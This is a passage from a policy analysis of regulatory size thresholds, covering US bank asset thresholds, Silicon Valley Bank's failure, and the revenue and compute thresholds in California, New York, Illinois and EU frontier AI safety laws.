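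The evidence on slower growth is stronger than the evidence on lending. Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti (2021), in *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry*, confirm that banks grew more slowly as they approached $10 billion in assets, mainly by taking in fewer new deposits. But they find that these banks cut back on buying securities, not on lending, and they find no rise in loan rates. They point out that Bouwman and colleagues studied syndicated loans, which several banks make together, usually to large companies. Ballew and colleagues looked at banks' total interest income and at rates on small construction loans, so both findings could be right.

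Small businesses may pay more to borrow from a bank once its assets pass $10 billion. Dhasmana (2026), in *Regulatory Thresholds and the Supply of Small Business Credit*, studied loans that the government partly guarantees. After Dodd-Frank, banks just above $10 billion charged higher rates and made smaller and shorter loans, relative to banks just below. Dhasmana subtracts any difference at $10 billion from 2006 to 2009, before the Act. This doesn't fully correct for self-selection, because banks began to gather below the threshold only after the Act. The banks that chose to cross may have been the ones that could charge their borrowers more.

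### A cost of 0.41% of profits, or much more

Alvero and colleagues used the bunching to estimate what the duties cost. In their model a bank has to offer higher interest rates to attract more deposits, so the last deposits it takes in earn it almost nothing. If it would like to have assets of A but stays at a threshold T, it keeps this share of its profits:

(T/A) × (1 + ln(A/T))

Alvero and colleagues estimate that a bank that would otherwise have about $11 billion in assets does equally well by staying at $10 billion or crossing the threshold. Such a bank keeps 99.6% of its profits by staying at $10 billion, so they conclude that the duties that begin there cost a bank 0.41% of its yearly profits. At the $50 billion threshold, the bank for which the two choices are equal would otherwise have about $52 billion, which implies a further cost of 0.11% of profits.

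If profits are 1.6% of assets, the average in their data, a $10 billion bank pays about $660,000 a year and a $50 billion bank pays $4.16 million, which would cover the salaries of 52 compliance officers. Banks report far higher costs in surveys. One by *Bank Director* magazine put them at 9.9% of profits, and another by the American Action Forum, a think tank, put them at 1.8%. Alvero and colleagues suspect that banks exaggerate these costs to win lighter rules.

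That is likely, but their figure depends heavily on the assumption that the last deposits earn almost nothing. If every dollar of assets earned the same profit, a bank that stayed at $10 billion instead of growing to $11 billion would give up 9% of its profits, and the same bunching would imply a cost more than twenty times as high. The true cost is presumably somewhere in between. The model also assumes, as Dharmapala did for companies near $75 million of public float, that every bank near the threshold can respond. If some can't, this assumption also makes the estimate too low.

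Alvero and colleagues also found no clear increase in what banks above $10 billion spent on lawyers, auditors, data processing or staff. But some costs, such as holding more capital, don't appear as expenses.

In their model, Dodd-Frank lowers the output of firms that borrow from banks by only 0.02%. It also raises the market share of banks above $50 billion, even though they face the heaviest duties, because banks between $10 billion and $50 billion limit their growth to stay below the next threshold and fewer small banks enter the market.

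### Crossing by merger

Ballew and colleagues identified 93 banks that had reached at least $8 billion in assets before 2015, and only three of them were still below the $10 billion threshold at the end of 2016. Banks typically slowed their growth as they approached the threshold, then bought another bank to get well past it.

This makes sense if much of the cost is fixed. Suppose the duties cost $8 million a year and a bank with $9.8 billion in assets earns 1% on any assets it adds. If it grows to $10.3 billion, it earns an extra $5 million and ends up $3 million worse off. If it buys a bank with $3 billion in assets, it earns an extra $30 million, which leaves $22 million to cover the cost of the purchase. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Nicoletti also attributes the mergers to a larger bank's ability to spread the fixed costs over more assets.

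Nicoletti, Iselin and Ballew (2018), in *Bright Lines*, found that banks approaching $10 billion in assets were more likely to make an acquisition than similar banks had been before Dodd-Frank, and that they paid more and bought larger banks. In a later article, the same researchers add that the acquired banks were riskier, and that the buyers had earned less on their assets while they waited below the threshold. Dodd-Frank was intended to make the banking system safer, but it seems to have pushed some banks into larger and riskier acquisitions.

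The $50 billion threshold seems to have discouraged mergers. Gelinas summarises a study by Bindal, Bouwman and Johnson, who found that banks below $50 billion became less likely to buy other banks, while those below $10 billion became more likely to. A purchase that took a bank slightly past $50 billion would have brought the heavier duties without making the bank large enough to compete with those that have trillions of dollars in assets. Gelinas worries that this protected the largest banks from new rivals. The Kansas City Fed also suggests that Dodd-Frank's thresholds may have slowed banks' growth by discouraging mergers. But few banks are near $50 billion, and Liberty Street Economics found no systematic evidence that banks avoided that threshold.

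Lawmakers may also want slower growth. Jeremy Stein, a former Fed governor, compared capital requirements that increase with a bank's size to a progressive tax on size. If very large banks endanger the whole economy, a rule that discourages banks from growing that large works as intended. This is a reasonable defence of the higher thresholds but a weak one of the $10 billion threshold, because few people consider a bank of that size a danger to the whole system.

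### From one step to a ladder

The Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act, which Congress passed in 2018, raised the threshold for the Fed's stricter standards from $50 billion in assets to $100 billion (Banes, De Ghenghi et al., 2019, *Visual Memorandum*). It also ended the requirement that banks with less than $250 billion run their own stress tests, but left the thresholds for the fee cap and the Bureau's examinations at $10 billion.

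In 2019 the regulators divided banks with more than $100 billion in assets into four categories under the tailoring rules. Size matters most, but ABA Banking Journal's *Fed Finalizes Regulatory Tailoring Proposal for Large Firms* (2019) lists other measures that can affect a bank's category, including its international activity and its reliance on short-term funding from financial markets. The table summarises the main duties described in the Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026).

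| Category | Total assets | Main duties added at this step |
|---|---|---|
| None | Below $100 billion | None of the large-bank duties |
| IV | $100 billion to $250 billion | A stress test by the Fed every two years, liquidity requirements |
| III | $250 billion to $700 billion | The Fed's stress test every year, the bank's own test every two years, an extra limit on borrowing, tighter liquidity rules |
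| II | $700 billion or more | The bank's own test every year, stricter liquidity rules, unrealised losses on some securities count against capital |
| I | Banks important to the global financial system | Extra capital and other funds that can absorb losses |

Regulators identify category I banks with a score built from 12 indicators of size, complexity and links to other banks. Even this score has no clear point at which a bank becomes dangerous to the financial system, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Systemic Risk Regulation* (2017). Using more measures of risk makes the categories less crude, but regulators still have to choose the cutoffs.

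Bunching at the old $50 billion threshold fell after the 2018 Act. Alvero and colleagues estimate that the cost of crossing that threshold almost disappeared and that the cost of crossing $10 billion fell by about half, though they had only about a year of data from after the change. The Cleveland Fed, using data up to 2023, also found less bunching at $50 billion, and the rate at which banks grew past that size roughly doubled.

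After the tailoring rules took effect, banks began to bunch just below $100 billion in assets, many of them around $90 billion. Bunching below $250 billion was weaker. The Cleveland Fed suggests this is because a bank takes on entirely new duties at $100 billion, whereas most of the changes at $250 billion require it to do the same things more often or more strictly.

The new thresholds haven't stopped banks from growing. Five banks crossed $100 billion after the rules took effect, compared with four earlier in the study period, and four crossed $250 billion, compared with two. Deposits grew during the pandemic and inflation raised the dollar value of banks' assets, so some of these banks might have crossed anyway. The evidence for bunching is also weaker than it looks, because there are so few banks and the study counts each one once per quarter. A single bank that stays at $95 billion for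 three years adds twelve observations below the threshold.

Graduated duties therefore seem to have reduced banks' response to the $50 billion threshold and moved some of it to $100 billion. The size of each step matters more than the number of steps, because a schedule that imposes most of its new duties at the first threshold still gives firms an incentive to stay just below it.

### Silicon Valley Bank

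Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) held deposits for technology companies and their investors. Most of these deposits exceeded the government insurance limit, and the bank invested much of the money in long-term securities. When interest rates rose in 2022, those securities lost value. On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. California's bank regulator closed SVB that day.

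Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own supervision, led by its vice chair Michael Barr. SVB's parent company tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and had about $212 billion in assets when it failed. This implies that it had roughly $70 billion in 2019, so it was already well above Dodd-Frank's original $50 billion threshold before its fastest growth began. Because Congress had raised the threshold to $100 billion, the stricter standards didn't apply to it then.

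The delays continued after SVB passed $100 billion in assets. According to the Federal Reserve's review, responsibility for the bank moved in February 2021 from the staff who supervise regional banks to those who supervise large ones. The rules then gave the bank a long transition period, so the Fed's stricter standards first applied in July 2022, eight months before SVB failed. Supervisors also received permission to postpone the bank's first rating under the large-bank system by six months, to August 2022.

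Averaging adds to such delays. The Fed assigns banks to categories by their average assets over four quarters, and the faster a bank grows, the further this average falls below its current assets. The table compares two hypothetical banks, assuming that the duties begin one year after the average reaches $100 billion.

| | Grows 5% a year | Triples in two years |
|---|---|---|
| Actual assets when the average reaches $100 billion | $102 billion | $121 billion |
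| Actual assets when the duties begin | $107 billion | $210 billion |

Both banks get the same amount of time, but the second more than doubles in size between passing $100 billion and becoming subject to the duties. A phase-in measured in years therefore gives the most relief to the fastest-growing firms, which in banking are often those that most need supervision. An SVB director told supervisors in 2022 that controls always lag growth.

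The change of supervisors also caused problems. The team grew from about eight people to 20, but the new members needed time to get to know the bank, and they inherited its good ratings. Supervisors had rated SVB's liquidity as strong after the limited reviews they use for smaller banks, relying on a standard measure that treated its large, uninsured deposits as stable. When the new team found serious problems in November 2021, staff wondered whether they could reasonably downgrade a bank rated satisfactory in July. Supervisors were also reluctant to apply large-bank standards early, because policymakers had told them to keep burdens on smaller banks light.

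The review reached four main conclusions:

- SVB's directors and managers failed to manage its risks.
- Supervisors didn't appreciate how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew.
- When they did find problems, they failed to make the bank fix them quickly enough.
- The tailoring rules, and a change of policy towards less assertive supervision, lowered standards and made supervision less effective.

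### Would stricter rules have saved it?

The American Action Forum accepts the review's criticism of SVB's managers and supervisors but rejects its criticism of the 2018 reform. It considers inflation and the Fed's interest rate increases the other main causes of the bank's failure. The review, as quoted in Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), says that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient.

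Much of the evidence in the review supports the sceptics. SVB had been breaching its own limits on interest rate risk on and off since 2017. Supervisors noticed weaknesses in this area in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but only gave advice until November 2022. Once the stricter standards applied, SVB repeatedly failed its own liquidity tests. Its managers took some steps to raise more cash, but also switched to more optimistic assumptions. Failing the tests broke the Fed's rules, yet supervisors treated the failures as an operational matter. The bank and its supervisors did so little with the standards they had that applying the same standards two years earlier might not have changed much.

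Rising interest rates do not fully explain SVB's failure either, since they affected every American bank and most survived. SVB had also removed the hedges that would have protected it. The strongest argument against the delays is that SVB took in the uninsured deposits and bought most of the securities before July 2022, so the liquidity standards came after it had built up the risks they were meant to limit. Earlier standards would have given supervisors a reason to examine the bank's funding while it was still easy to change, though it is impossible to know how much those standards would have achieved.

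### The thresholds in 2026

Congress set the $10 billion threshold in 2010 and has not adjusted it for inflation. American consumer prices have risen by roughly half since then, so the threshold is now equivalent to about $6.7 billion in 2010 dollars. A bank that holds its assets at $9.9 billion shrinks in real terms every year, which may help explain why so few banks stay there. Congress does require inflation adjustments for some other thresholds, such as the revenue cap for newly listed companies. Indexing would stop a threshold from gradually covering smaller banks, but it wouldn't remove the notch. Zywicki (2026), in *Regulatory Tripwires*, argues more broadly that badly chosen size thresholds can replace regulatory reasoning and fail to match oversight to risk.

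The higher thresholds still seem to influence banks' plans. Advisor Perspectives (2025) described regional banks as too big to stay the size they are but worried about growing just past the next regulatory threshold. It suggested that mergers might increase because regulators under President Trump had become more open to them. If banks near $100 billion behave as those near $10 billion did, some will cross the threshold by buying a competitor.

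In June 2025 the regulators also proposed revising some of the capital rules for the largest banks, and in March 2026 they proposed broader changes to capital requirements. The Cleveland Fed's data end in 2023, so its results don't reflect either proposal.

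## California, New York and Illinois: frontier AI duties above $500 million in revenue

California's AI safety law has only two thresholds, whereas American bank rules now add duties at several levels of assets. A few of the California law's duties begin at a level of training compute, and the rest begin at a level of revenue.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), addresses "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. For example, the model might help someone make a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. Developers must explain how they manage these risks and must report safety incidents to the state. They don't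 need the state's permission to release a model, and the model doesn't have to pass a safety test.

A company becomes a frontier developer when it uses, or begins to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model. The total includes fine-tuning and other later training, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by dividing the work into stages. A frontier developer is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

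| | Every frontier developer | Extra duties of large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | Publish seven basic facts, such as the release date, languages and intended uses | Summarise the assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the part played by outside evaluators |
| Safety plan | None | Publish a "frontier AI framework", follow it and review it every year |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | None |
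| Models used inside the company | None | Send the state a summary of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Public statements | Say nothing materially false about catastrophic risk | Say nothing materially false about following the framework |
| Staff who raise concerns | Don't silence or punish them, and tell them their rights | Provide an anonymous channel and report to directors every quarter |
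| Fines under the law | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The framework is probably the most expensive requirement. It has to cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides whether a model is dangerous, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased models from theft. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change.

The fines make the notch at $500 million larger than the difference in duties alone would. A smaller frontier developer breaks the law if it conceals a serious incident, but the law sets no fine for doing so. Its staff can still sue if it punishes them for reporting a danger.

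The look-back period gives developers some time before the heavier duties begin. Suppose a developer earns $300 million in 2026 and $900 million in 2027. It becomes a large frontier developer, with all the extra duties, on 1 January 2028. If its sales have grown steadily, they are by then running at about $1.5 billion a year. A developer that grew by 10% to $528 million in 2027 would have sales running at only about $550 million a year on the same date. As with Silicon Valley Bank, the delay lets the fastest-growing firm get furthest past the threshold before the duties apply.

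A developer leaves the upper tier in the January after a year in which its revenue was $500 million or less. It therefore has less reason to fear crossing the threshold than American companies had in 2004, when they had to stay well below the entry threshold for two years to leave the stricter audit rules.

Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it. A laboratory with $20 million in sales is a large frontier developer if it belongs to a group with $10 billion in sales. Counting affiliates' revenue together removes most of the benefit of splitting a company, which saved firms tax in Japan and the Netherlands. But the law doesn't say what share of the votes counts as control.

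### How the threshold rose from $100 million

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, had no revenue threshold. It applied to models trained with 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Newsom vetoed it in 2024, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. SB 53 at first had only a compute threshold. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) added a threshold of $100 million in yearly revenue to protect smaller start-ups.

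That figure lasted less than two months. By 2 September, the bill used $500 million instead, according to a floor analysis by the California Legislature (2025). On 11 September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the higher threshold among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". The changes also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes the law as weakened after lobbying by the technology industry.

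The September amendments also created the lighter tier. In the July version, a developer with less than $100 million in revenue had no duties, however large its models. Under the final law, every frontier developer must provide at least the basic report and the incident reports. The amendments therefore reduced the duties of developers with $100 million to $500 million in revenue and increased them for frontier developers below $100 million.

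The higher revenue threshold mattered mainly for challengers that might later train a model above 10^26 operations. Hardly any company benefited from it immediately. By mid-2025, OpenAI and xAI were the only developers publicly known to have trained such a model, and both had revenue far above either threshold.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still opposed the bill after the revenue threshold was raised, writing that the law should depend on a model's risk and not on its developer's size. Anthropic supported the exemption, arguing that smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models. The revenue test matters only for developers that have already trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations, which weakens this argument. Both sides had commercial interests. Anthropic is well above the threshold, and the trade groups represent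 large technology companies, which would benefit if smaller rivals had the same costs.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. It originally covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for one model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). An amendment replaced this test with California's revenue test. It also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The law still differs from California's in giving developers only 72 hours to report an incident and making large developers pay towards the cost of oversight, according to MultiState's *New York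 Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and lets a new state office make further rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Illinois followed with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses the same two thresholds but imposes more duties on developers above the second. From 2027 large frontier developers must file a yearly disclosure statement and pay a share of the state's costs. From 2028 they must publish a framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law. A developer that becomes large after that has 90 days before it needs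 an auditor, a phase-in that California's law lacks. The maximum fines are the same as New York's and likewise apply only to large developers.

Illinois will require audits starting in 2028, and they may be hard to arrange because the AI auditing industry is new. When California's bill still required audits, the Assembly committee postponed them until 2030 to give the industry time to grow.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the three states' thresholds materially identical, so a developer that passes $500 million in revenue enters the upper tier in all three at the same time. One framework could probably satisfy most of the requirements, but the costs of the fees, the audit and any fines add up.

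### Which developers are above the threshold

Brookings estimates that California's law covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. All of these have billions of dollars in revenue. xAI also belongs on the list, if only because the revenue of the social network X, which has the same controlling owner, counts towards the $500 million threshold.

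Such lists are partly guesswork, because developers rarely publish their training compute. Brookings wrote that no model had yet passed 10^26 operations, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that a handful have.

It is harder to name developers in the lighter tier. The most likely are well-funded laboratories that sell little, such as Safe Superintelligence, but they have no duties until they begin training a model above the compute threshold. Revenue in 2025 determines a developer's tier in 2026, so a developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2026 stays in the lighter tier until January 2027. A developer wouldn't avoid the duties by moving to another state or country because, as Crowell & Moring points out, the laws apply to any developer whose models people in California, New York or Illinois can use.

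### The case against a revenue threshold

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, makes the most detailed case against the threshold in *More on SB 53*. He cites the French duties that start at 50 employees and argues that a revenue threshold will distort firms' growth in the same way, leaving fewer firms to compete with the largest developers. He also objects that the law counts revenue from every line of business, and that a developer's revenue is unrelated to how dangerous its models are.

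Whether the threshold keeps challengers from growing depends on how the cost of the duties compares with what a developer would give up to avoid them, which the next part estimates. The French comparison is of limited help because most of the bunching there disappeared when researchers used payroll records, and an AI developer with investors and auditors can't simply underreport its revenue.

Chilson cites a count of about 9,100 American companies with sales above $500 million, including banks, hospital systems and retailers. Because the threshold uses company-wide revenue, any of them would be a large frontier developer as soon as it trained its own frontier model, while a start-up with a better model might face only the lighter duties. Bommasani and colleagues had also warned earlier that thresholds based on the whole developer could cover established companies that are only exploring AI.

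The law partly addresses this concern, because a bank or retailer has no duties unless it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler estimated that training at that threshold would have cost about $70 million in mid-2024. A company prepared to spend that much on a model can probably afford a safety plan. Chilson himself expects that companies outside the AI industry will almost certainly license a model whatever the law requires, because licensing is so much cheaper.

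Counting only AI revenue would also require Google to decide how much of its search advertising revenue comes from AI-written answers, and Microsoft to decide how much of an Office subscription pays for its AI assistant. Total revenue is a cruder measure, but it is much harder to manipulate than AI revenue, which companies near the threshold could shift to other products on paper.

Chilson's third objection is the strongest. He writes, "A 10^26-FLOP model doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it." A developer that gives its model away can have millions of users and no revenue, which weakens the reply that revenue is a rough guide to how many people use a model, and so to how much harm it could do. The usual argument about fixed costs is also weak here, because a developer that can spend $70 million on one training run doesn't obviously need protection from a compliance cost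 of a few million dollars.

Like Bommasani and colleagues, the trade groups cite DeepSeek to illustrate this objection. But the example shows a problem with the compute threshold instead, because removing the revenue test wouldn't have brought DeepSeek's V3 model under the law. By DeepSeek's published figures, V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, and has 37 billion active parameters, the numerical values it uses to process each token. At the standard estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, training took about 3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of the compute threshold.

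California's legislators acknowledge in their findings that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that further legislation may then be necessary. Chilson therefore advises companies to expect the exemption to shrink or disappear. Developers who believe him have less reason to limit their growth to stay exempt.

The "regulatory cliff" worry that Brookings reports could arise at either the compute threshold or the revenue threshold. Crossing the compute threshold adds little for a developer with little revenue, since most companies announce the seven basic facts anyway. It adds much more for a company that already earns more than $500 million, because crossing 10^26 operations brings both tiers of duties at once. A high-revenue company testing whether to build its own models therefore has the most reason to stay below the compute threshold.

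Brookings also gives two reasons to expect a weak response. Much of the law repeats what leading developers already claim to do, so it should add only modest costs for them. Start-ups may also adopt similar practices early because customers, investors and potential buyers come to expect them. A challenger that already has a framework when it reaches $500 million in revenue would have less left to spend on compliance. Some venture capitalists worry that these expectations will raise costs even for companies the law exempts.

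### How much would a developer give up to stay below $500 million?

Suppose, for illustration, that the extra duties cost $5 million a year. That would pay for 12 specialists at $300,000 each and leave $1.4 million for auditors, lawyers and state fees. By comparison, the median company with a public float of $75 million to $250 million estimated its Section 404 costs at about $500,000 a year.

Suppose also that each extra dollar of revenue leaves the developer 50 cents after paying for the computing and staff needed to serve the customer. A developer that stops at $500 million saves $5 million but loses 50 cents for every dollar of revenue it could have had above that. It breaks even at $10 million of lost revenue, so only a developer that would otherwise have had revenue between $500 million and $510 million would gain by holding back.

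A developer whose sales triple every year passes through that range in about a week. Such growth is rare among AI developers, but OpenAI says its annualised revenue roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025.

Because the law uses calendar-year totals, many fast-growing developers would skip the range just above $500 million. A developer that earns $200 million one year and $600 million the next never has to decide whether to stop at $500 million. If a developer's revenue triples every year, the chance that any of its yearly totals falls between $500 million and $510 million is about one in 55.

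The range widens if the duties cost more or each extra dollar of revenue brings in less profit.

| Yearly cost of the duties | Profit on each extra dollar | Revenue at which crossing breaks even | Time to get there if sales triple every year | Time if sales grow 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 50 cents | $510 million | 1 week | 6 weeks |
| $20 million | 50 cents | $540 million | Just under 4 weeks | 5 months |
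| $5 million | 5 cents | $600 million | 2 months | 1 year |
| $100 million | 50 cents | $700 million | Nearly 4 months | 22 months |

The same arithmetic supports the decision to raise the threshold. At the original $100 million, duties costing $5 million would have affected developers on course for revenue of up to $110 million. A developer whose revenue tripled every year would have needed about a month to grow by that 10%, compared with a week to grow by 2% at the $500 million threshold.

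Many AI developers lose money, but an overall loss doesn't necessarily change the estimate. A developer can spend billions on training new models and still make 50 cents on each extra dollar of sales. The estimate changes if serving the next customer costs more than the customer pays. Turning that customer away would then save money even without a threshold, so a developer that keeps selling must expect the growth to pay off later.

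In that case, the value investors put on growth is a better guide. Duties costing $5 million a year forever are worth about $71 million today at a discount rate of 7%. If investors value the company at ten times its yearly revenue, giving up $7.1 million in yearly sales lowers its value by the same $71 million, so the affected range is slightly narrower than before. For a struggling company worth only one year's revenue, the range would be ten times as wide, extending up to $571 million. Such a company would have more reason to stay small but would also be less likely to challenge the market leaders.

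Delayed releases could cost far more than paperwork. The law lets a developer publish its report on the day it releases a model, so the report needn't delay the release. But a large developer can be fined for not following its own framework, so it may postpone a release until its assessments are complete. Suppose that once a year it delays by a month a model that would bring in $30 million a month. The delay would cost $15 million in profit, bringing the total cost to $20 million and the break-even revenue to $540 million. If the delay permanently lost customers to a competitor, the cost might approach the $100 million in the last row of the table. Even then, a developer whose revenue tripled every year would pass through the range in less than four months.

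Slow growth modestly strengthens the incentive to stay below the threshold. A developer with $500 million in revenue that grows by 1% a year loses $2.5 million in the first year after crossing, compared with staying put. It breaks even in the second year and recovers the loss by the end of the third. The hypothetical French firm that adds one worker a year needs 19 years to recover its loss, because its duties cost much more relative to its growth. The developer's duties cost $5 million a year, or 1% of $500 million in revenue, while the value-added tax that slows the growth of small British companies takes about 11% of sales.

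Delaying revenue until the next year would cost a developer less than giving it up. A developer heading for $515 million might persuade a customer to sign a $20 million licence in January instead of December, postponing the duties by a year at almost no cost. Subscriptions and usage fees are harder to move, because accountants generally record them as customers use the service. If developers near $500 million respond to the threshold at all, they seem most likely to do so by delaying revenue, which would delay oversight slightly but not harm competition.

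Based on these figures, the revenue threshold seems unlikely to make a serious challenger stop growing. But the figures depend on the $5 million, which regulators could raise by demanding more. Chilson points to a further cost that is hard to predict. Large developers have to share staff complaints with their directors every quarter, and he expects lawyers to use those records in lawsuits against the developers.

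### Restructuring to avoid the duties

A company can avoid the duties more cheaply by letting someone else train the model. Chilson notes that a company with more than $500 million in revenue can license another developer's model and customise it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) likewise says that New York's law does not count companies as frontier developers if they only use, license or host other developers' models, or build applications on them.

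It is less clear whether the duties apply to a company that extensively retrains the licensed model. Chilson believes they do not. A reader of his post replied that the compute total includes the original training run as well as later fine-tuning, so a company that fine-tunes a frontier model might count as having trained one. The wording allows either reading. A cautious company would customise the model only lightly or ask the state first.

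Licensing a model is harmless for most companies, and it needn't weaken oversight, because the original developer must still meet its duties. It would matter more if a potential challenger gave up building its own models. But licensing already saves such a company tens of millions of dollars in training costs, so avoiding another $5 million a year would rarely change its decision.

Chilson also warns that large companies may outsource regulated work to smaller, exempt ones. A retailer with $5 billion in sales might pay a start-up to train a frontier model for it. If the retailer doesn't control the start-up, and the state doesn't treat the retailer as having initiated the training, the work falls into the lighter tier. The start-up can do only so much of this work before it loses the exemption, because the retailer's payments count as its revenue. One contract for a $70 million training run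 leaves it well below the threshold, but a series of them would push it over.

If a large cloud company takes control of a laboratory with $50 million in revenue, their combined revenue puts the laboratory in the upper tier. The look-back to the previous year's revenue might not delay this, because the law doesn't specify whether that revenue includes the revenue of a company that has since become an affiliate. The laboratory stays in the lighter tier if the cloud company doesn't take control, so investors could prefer minority stakes, long computing contracts or special voting rights that fall just short of control.

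The case of the Japanese trucking group S-Line shows how much such arrangements depend on the definition of control. Illinois may be slightly stricter, since its definition of a person includes a group of people acting in concert. But $5 million a year is trivial to a company that can buy an AI laboratory, so merger rules and taxes probably influence the structure of these deals much more.

Neither *More on SB 53* nor Brookings names a company that has restructured for this reason. Chilson was writing before the bill passed, and Brookings reports only what observers fear. Bunching would also be impossible to measure, because fewer than ten developers are above the threshold. Evidence would have to come from a company's own contracts or records, and many AI developers are private and don't publish their revenue.

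### Laboratories with money but little revenue

The exemption's most awkward beneficiaries are well-funded laboratories that sell little. Money from investors isn't revenue, so such a laboratory can raise billions of dollars, train a model using more than 10^26 operations and remain in the lighter tier without restructuring or holding back sales.

Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, shows how this could happen. It had raised about $3 billion by April 2025, and its founding plan was to sell nothing until it had built a safe AI system more capable than people. If such a laboratory trained a frontier model and kept it in-house, it wouldn't have to produce the basic report, which is required only when a developer releases a model. It also wouldn't have to send summaries of the risks of using the model internally to the state, because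 only large frontier developers must do that. It would still have to report serious incidents and protect staff who raise concerns.

This gap is substantial because a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it. The Assembly committee cited this as a reason to require the summaries, noting that the most serious risks may appear well before release. A laboratory without customers may also use its best model more heavily for its own research than a company that must serve millions of customers.

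New York's original test would have covered a well-funded laboratory without revenue, because it measured spending on computing. The amendment that aligned New York's law with California's simplified compliance for developers that operate in both states, but it moved such laboratories out of the upper tier.

The threshold might influence business decisions, most clearly at a laboratory with little revenue. Such a laboratory could give its model away or charge very little to gain users, which would postpone both revenue and oversight. Avoiding the duties wouldn't save enough to justify this on its own, but a laboratory that already wanted to put users before revenue would also gain a regulatory advantage.

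California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The law says that "large frontier developer" should cover "well-resourced" developers. A laboratory with $3 billion in the bank could fit that description and still fall below the revenue threshold. The department must also consider whether developers can tell in advance if they will be covered, and whether outsiders can check. Only the legislature can change the threshold. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

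## European Union: AI duties above 10^25 operations of training compute

The European Union's AI Act has no revenue threshold for its duties on AI models. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and almost no sales has the heaviest duties if it trains a large enough model and offers it in the EU. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that these duties apply even if the laboratory gives the model away. The Act excludes research and development before a model goes on the market, so a laboratory that doesn't offer its models to others mostly escapes the Act, much as it would escape the upper tier in California.

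### A lower step at 10^23 and an upper step at 10^25

The Act's duties on models apply to "general-purpose" models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. In 2025 the European Commission, which enforces these rules, published guidelines on which models it considers general-purpose. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission looks for at least 10^23 operations of training compute and an ability to generate language, images or video. The compute figure is only an indicator, so a weather model trained with more compute would probably still fall outside the rules because it does one job.

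A developer of a general-purpose model has to:

- keep technical documentation on the model
- give information to companies that build products on it
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data

Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model reaches the upper threshold.

The upper step applies to models with "systemic risk". The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that these are the most advanced models at a given time, or models with an equivalent impact. Because outsiders cannot easily judge how advanced a model is, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations qualifies. The total includes operations used for fine-tuning, as in California, and for generating synthetic training data.

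A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will cross it. Because developers plan their training compute in advance, they may have to notify the Commission before training ends. A developer can argue in its notification that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, this means showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. The Commission can reject the argument.

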